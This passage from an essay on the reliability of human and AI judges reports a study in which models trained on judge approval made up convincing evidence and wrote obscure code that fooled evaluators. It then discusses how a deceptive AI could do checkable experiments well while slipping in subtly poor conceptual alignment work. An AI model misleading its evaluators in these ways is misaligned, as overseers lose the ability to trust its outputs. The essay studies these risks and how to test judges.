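| Questions, judge trained on chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task-specific judge, readers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, since each question had two possible answers. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group had become lazier. In each test, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes after the training, so the change didn't come from a few gullible people.

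The trained question-answering model made up evidence that readers found more convincing, and it kept to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model had often contradicted itself. Programs written after training were harder to read and passed the handful of tests that people wrote for them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers fooled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded rather than the training method.

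The models were small and are now old, and a reader with an hour would have caught more than a reader with three minutes. The tasks also had known answers, which Wen and colleagues needed to measure the damage. They suggest that developers who look over a few outputs could be misled in the same way into thinking their model has improved.

### Can people check AI-written alignment research?

Alignment researchers disagree about how far this threatens the plan, which Leike supports, of having AI systems do alignment research while people check it.

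Some sceptics point out, as a counterexample, that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. They argue that people believe judging is easier than producing because they think of tasks where it is, and that these tasks are also the easiest to delegate, so experience of delegating is a biased sample.

Defenders reply that a supervisor only has to check the program in front of her, not every possible program. If she can't tell whether it stops, she can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand at least six inches tall needs no precise measurements if she can insist on a pile that is obviously tall enough. This reply works well when the producer is honest or careless, but less well when the producer has learned what looks plain to the supervisor. In Wen and colleagues'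 study, rejecting anything unclear would have helped the programmers, because the trained model's code was harder to read, but it would have hurt the readers, because the misleading arguments were more coherent than the ones they replaced.

Defenders reply next that the supervisor needn't find the flaw herself. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but once somebody claims to have found one, she can often confirm it by watching them break in. A second AI system could look for flaws, leaving the person to check its claims. Sceptics answer that jurors often hear one lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case and still decide wrongly. They add that we wouldn't notice flaws nobody can recognise, so the lack of examples proves little. Defenders say we can look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm. In contests to hide malicious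 behaviour in innocent-looking code, they find that laypeople usually recognise the trick quickly once someone points it out. That is encouraging for software, where a demonstration can settle the argument, but nobody can run such a demonstration for an essay on how future AI systems might behave.

Another argument for scepticism is that only a tiny share of all the possible ten-page research proposals that would convince a reviewer would be good. It is much harder for a proposal to be both good and convincing than just convincing. Defenders object that the same would be true of proposals by human researchers, some of which are good. Human authors don't draw at random from all the convincing proposals, because they are usually trying to work out what is true. The selection arithmetic suggests that the share of convincing proposals that are good matters less than how often the producer makes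 convincing but bad ones, and how hard anyone searches for convincing ones. If one proposal in 100 is convincing but bad, a reviewer who reads four runs little risk of being misled, whereas one who reads only the most convincing of 100 runs a serious risk.

Some defenders place alignment research between mathematics, where recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, and fields that rest on complicated judgements, where the advantage is small. They concede that when review is quick, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work, but they expect the reverse when review is long and includes well-informed critics. The people Wen and colleagues tested had a few minutes and no critics, so their failure is evidence for the first claim but does not test the second.

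A more useful question may be which parts of the research people can evaluate. Some of it aims to raise a measured score, and the main risk is that the score is a bad measure. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where a reviewer can check whether a theory's predictions came true. Conceptual work, such as an argument about which dangers to expect or why a system is safe, may yield no prediction that anyone can test yet. Reviewers then have to judge the argument itself, as philosophers do, and philosophers have a poor record of reaching agreement.

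People who favour this division expect AI systems to automate experimental work first. Those systems could then make conceptual work easier to check by running experiments on how well people and models detect bad arguments. This is plausible, but it depends on the systems not trying to mislead anyone. Since people can check only the experiments, a deceptive system could do those well and do subtly poor conceptual work. Its record on experiments would then give reviewers a false reason to trust its arguments.

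## Making a judge more reliable

People find it hard to give a piece of writing a mark. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, point out that some markers are more severe than others, and that an average text tends to get a higher mark after a run of weak texts than after a run of strong ones. The simplest remedy is to show the judge two essays and ask which is better, instead of asking for a mark.

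### Comparing instead of scoring

Exam researchers call this comparative judgement. Each essay appears in many pairs, and a statistical model turns its wins and losses into a score. This avoids the problem of harsh marking, because judges never give marks.

Comparing essays does work, but apparently not because they are easier to judge side by side. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 English essays from a national school exam. Some examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 others had marked all of them in the usual way. For each pair that had been compared, Benton and Gallacher simulated the comparison by counting the essay a marker had marked higher as the winner.

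Scores from these imitation comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English tests about as well as scores from the real comparisons did. The benefit therefore came from combining many judgements of each essay in a statistical model. Adjusting ordinary marks for each marker's severity alone recovered almost half of the advantage that comparisons had over a single mark.

Comparing essays can also take longer than marking them. One comparison took 3.5 minutes and marking an essay took about 7, but each essay needed about 13 comparisons. Overall, comparing took as long as having three people mark every essay, but it predicted the other results only as well as marks from two people. Bouwer and colleagues cite a review of 49 such exercises in which reaching a reliability of 0.70 took about 12 comparisons per text. Since each comparison covers two texts, 100 texts would need 600 comparisons,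 or 35 hours at 3.5 minutes each.

Software can use earlier comparisons to choose which pairs to judge next, but the reliability it reports is then far too high. In Benton and Gallacher's data, the reported reliability was 0.97 with this method and 0.72 with random pairs, yet this method's scores predicted the other results less well.

Judge models don't clearly rank work better by comparing pieces than by scoring each one separately. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from their abstracts. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, chose the better paper in 1,160 pairs. The two rankings matched human reviewers' scores about equally well (rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41).

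However, 97% of the model's scores fell between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, scoring caught only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had rated below 6, while comparing caught 66.4%. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, adjusting each method's pass mark so that it rejected as many papers as the reviewers had. Scoring now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than comparing did, at about a quarter of the cost, though agreement was poor for both (kappas of 0.11 and 0.08).

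If you need a cutoff, you can keep the model's scores and move the pass mark. This doesn't help you find the single best piece, because 87 of the 232 papers tied for the model's highest score.

Comparing answers may even be less reliable than scoring them when a producer is trying to please the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise? (2025)* found that attractive but irrelevant features distracted judge models more when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone. But when Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction, training on comparisons produced better stories than training on scores. These results come from different tasks, so anyone choosing between the methods should try both on their own material.

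### Swapping the order

Judge models often favour a piece because it comes first or second, so the studies of research ideas counted a verdict only if it was right in both orders. *Before the Action (2026)*, which compares research hypotheses, instead turns the verdicts from the two orders into scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. For example, if the judge says A is significantly better when A comes first, A scores 1.0. If it then says B is better when B comes first, A scores 0.25. A's average is 0.625, and the pair counts as inconsistent because the two verdicts favour different pieces.

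Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a steady preference for one position. A judge whose choice changes with the order probably sees little difference between the pieces, so those pairs are also worth passing to someone else. But swapping the order can't remove a preference for length or polish, because the longer piece is longer in either position.

Scoring one piece at a time doesn't entirely avoid order bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise? (2026)* tested six judge models that scored texts against a written scale. Some favoured whichever option came first on the scale and others whichever came last, so the order of the options needs shuffling too.

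### Adding judges

When judges make independent mistakes, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges, where one judge has reliability *r*:

reliability of *k* judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single judge with a reliability of 0.2 is slightly worse than one of the comedians in Kruger and Dunning's study. Ten such judges together reach

10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

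It takes 36 of them to reach 0.90.

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested whether one careful judge is better than several quick ones at marking school-exam essays. The usual detailed mark scheme took about nine minutes per essay. They wrote a shorter scheme that took about three, so three examiners could mark each essay in roughly the time one examiner took with the detailed scheme.

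One quick marker's scores correlated 0.62 with the pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam, about the same as one careful marker's (0.63). The correlation rose to 0.71 with three quick markers and 0.73 with five. The reliability estimate rose from 0.63 with one marker to 0.90 with five. This matches the Spearman–Brown formula, but probably only because the estimate assumes independent errors. The correlation with the other essay is a better test of the formula, which predicts a rise from 0.62 to about 0.74 with five markers, close to the observed 0.73.

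The formula fails when judges share a bias. Suppose 20% of the variation in each judge's marks reflects quality, 30% reflects a shared liking for polish, and 50% is each judge's own error. The table uses Dunlap's formula to compare the share of random pairs that these judges and the independent ones above would judge correctly.

| Judges | Independent errors: reliability | Independent errors: pairs correct | Shared bias: apparent reliability | Shared bias: pairs correct |
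|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65% | 0.50 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 77% | 0.83 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 82% | 0.91 | 71% |
| 36 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.97 | 71% |

The biased panel looks more reliable at every size, but it never gets past 72% of pairs, however many judges join.

Copies of one model are the extreme case. When Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini three times on the same papers, a single run had a reliability of only 0.42. By the formula, averaging ten runs would raise this to 0.88, but that only means another ten runs would give nearly the same average. The average would still include any errors the model makes consistently.

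Combining different models as judges works better than combining copies of one model, though perhaps not by much. *Fairness or Fluency? (2026)* describes earlier findings that judge models favour their own output and other text that is predictable to them. Models trained on similar text are likely to share this preference. Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 75,800 conference reviews in which AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. Gong and colleagues trained models to sort research pitches by journal tier and also tried combining two of them. The best pair gained 1.6 percentage points in management and 3.5 in economics, but pairs did no better than the best single model in five of the eight fields, and combining three was always worse.

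Large human panels can also disappoint. In the same study, a single junior researcher named the right tier 31.7% of the time on average, and the majority vote of about 21 of them was right only about nine percentage points more often, even with ties excluded.

A panel is more promising when its judges make different mistakes. On 89 of the management pitches, at least one of the experts' majority and the combined models was right 77.5% of the time, though neither came close to that alone. No real panel would reach this figure, because nobody knows in advance which of the two to believe when they disagree.

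### Writing the criteria down

Judges also disagree because they look for different things, and a rubric can reduce that disagreement. Bouwer and colleagues cite a review in which rubric scoring was acceptably reliable when the raters were also trained. This guidance should help novices most, since they may not know what to look for.

In one experiment, undergraduates who had never rated children's writing judged 183 descriptions of a school, written by Belgian pupils for an imaginary alien. All the raters got the same criteria, such as the development of ideas and the structure of the text. Two raters also got five sample texts, from very poor to very good, with notes on their strengths and weaknesses. These two raters' scores were highly consistent and agreed well with pairwise comparisons by other students, though they bunched towards the middle of the scale. Because every rater had criteria,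 the study can't show how much the criteria helped.

More detailed criteria don't always make judges agree more. Exam boards in England have written increasingly elaborate mark schemes, but Walland and Benton report that these have not made essay marking as reliable as hoped. The schemes may also encourage teachers to concentrate on whatever earns marks. Bouwer and colleagues add that raters still interpret the same criteria differently, and that a text's quality may not be the sum of its parts. A story can have varied vocabulary and correct sentences without being worth reading, and those two qualities are much easier to put in a rubric than what makes a story worth reading.

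Experts may be unable to write down what they value. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 criteria for originality and usefulness that experts had helped produce. It put 27.1% of the management pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording the instructions for other models changed little. Their much smaller models did far better after seeing a few thousand past pitches with their tiers. We can't tell whether the criteria left out something important or the models applied them badly, but the examples were more useful either way.

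A rubric for a judge model should therefore pass a test before anyone relies on it. Fein and colleagues wrote several sets of instructions for judging Reddit stories and kept the set that best predicted votes on 500 past pairs. Some sets had the judge consider imagery and tension, while others had it just pick the story that would get more votes. Instructions rewritten by software did worse than the handwritten sets. A rubric that passes can still fail once a producer trains against it, as Motwani and colleagues' fixed rubric did.

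### Supplying critiques

A judge may overlook a flaw that she would recognise if someone pointed it out. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022, using the summaries with hidden flaws that unaided labellers seldom found. When the labellers could read a model's criticisms, they found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that people had planted.

That works when the judge can check the criticism. She can check "the summary gives the wrong year" against one line of the passage, but "the ending lacks emotional depth" gives her nothing specific to check. Huang and Zhou cite a similar result from 2023, when GPT-4 was useful for specific checks on research papers, such as finding errors that researchers had inserted, but was not yet good at evaluating whole papers. They also cite a 2026 finding that language models asked to verify an answer accepted a wrong one at least 76%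 of the time. A judge who relies on such a critic will often be told that a wrong answer is right.

Explanations can also mislead. The model that preferred an AI-written restaurant scene to Annie Ernaux's gave fluent reasons that might have persuaded a reader without a view of her own. In the study of students reviewing résumés, incorrect advice did no less harm when it came with an explanation.

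Asking a judge to write a critique before its verdict seems to add little in open-ended work. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 1,520 pitches from eight social sciences, and it was right 31.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 32.3% without. They cite older research in which people's overall judgements got worse when they had to put their reasons into words. Written reasoning can still help identify verdicts to ignore, because a model the team had trained to reason was far less accurate when its argument didn't fit its final answer.

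### Learning from outcomes, and acting only on confident verdicts

Training on past results improved judge models more than most of the other remedies did, for both stories and research ideas. It also made their confidence a useful guide to whether they were right, which was not true of untrained judges.

Gong and colleagues sorted their trained models' verdicts by the probability each model gave its chosen tier. The most confident 10% were right 94.6% of the time on average, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Over all pitches, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 85.5% across fields. The confident groups had only about 20 pitches in most fields, and a judge that is right 86% of the time has a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right.

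Untrained judges' confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right about a third of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 63 percentage points. The editors and board members were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For people, agreement between independent judges, or the size of the gap between two scores, may be more useful than how sure they say they are.

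A publisher with a well-trained judge could accept its confident verdicts and give the other manuscripts a trial, such as a reading by several editors or a small test with readers. To choose the cutoff, she would sort past cases by the judge's confidence and see where its accuracy falls below what she needs. If she needs 90%, 29 correct verdicts in a row above the cutoff would barely be enough to rule out a lower figure. If she acts only on the most confident 10% of verdicts, nine manuscripts in ten will still need a trial.

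The cutoff also goes out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and another on recent ones. The model trained on older articles was 46.7% accurate on new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the other. It also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because journals had become harder to get into.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

All four of these tests are possible without an answer key for new work:

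- Give the judge past cases whose outcomes you know and it doesn't, including failures and rejected work. Compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as choosing the longer piece.
- Slip some pieces in twice, as Hodgson did with the wine, far enough apart that a person won't remember them. Exam boards do something similar when they hide scripts that senior examiners have already marked among a junior marker's work. If the two marks for one piece differ as much as the marks for different pieces do, the judge is mostly guessing.
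- Show every pair in both orders, and count how often the verdict changes. If the judge scores against a written scale, reverse the order of the options as well.
- Plant work that is attractive but flawed. Take a weak piece, improve its style without fixing what is wrong with it, and see whether its score rises. Huang and Zhou cite a test in which a mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 conference papers, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores. If the judge will be choosing from hundreds of drafts, also read the ones it ranks highest.
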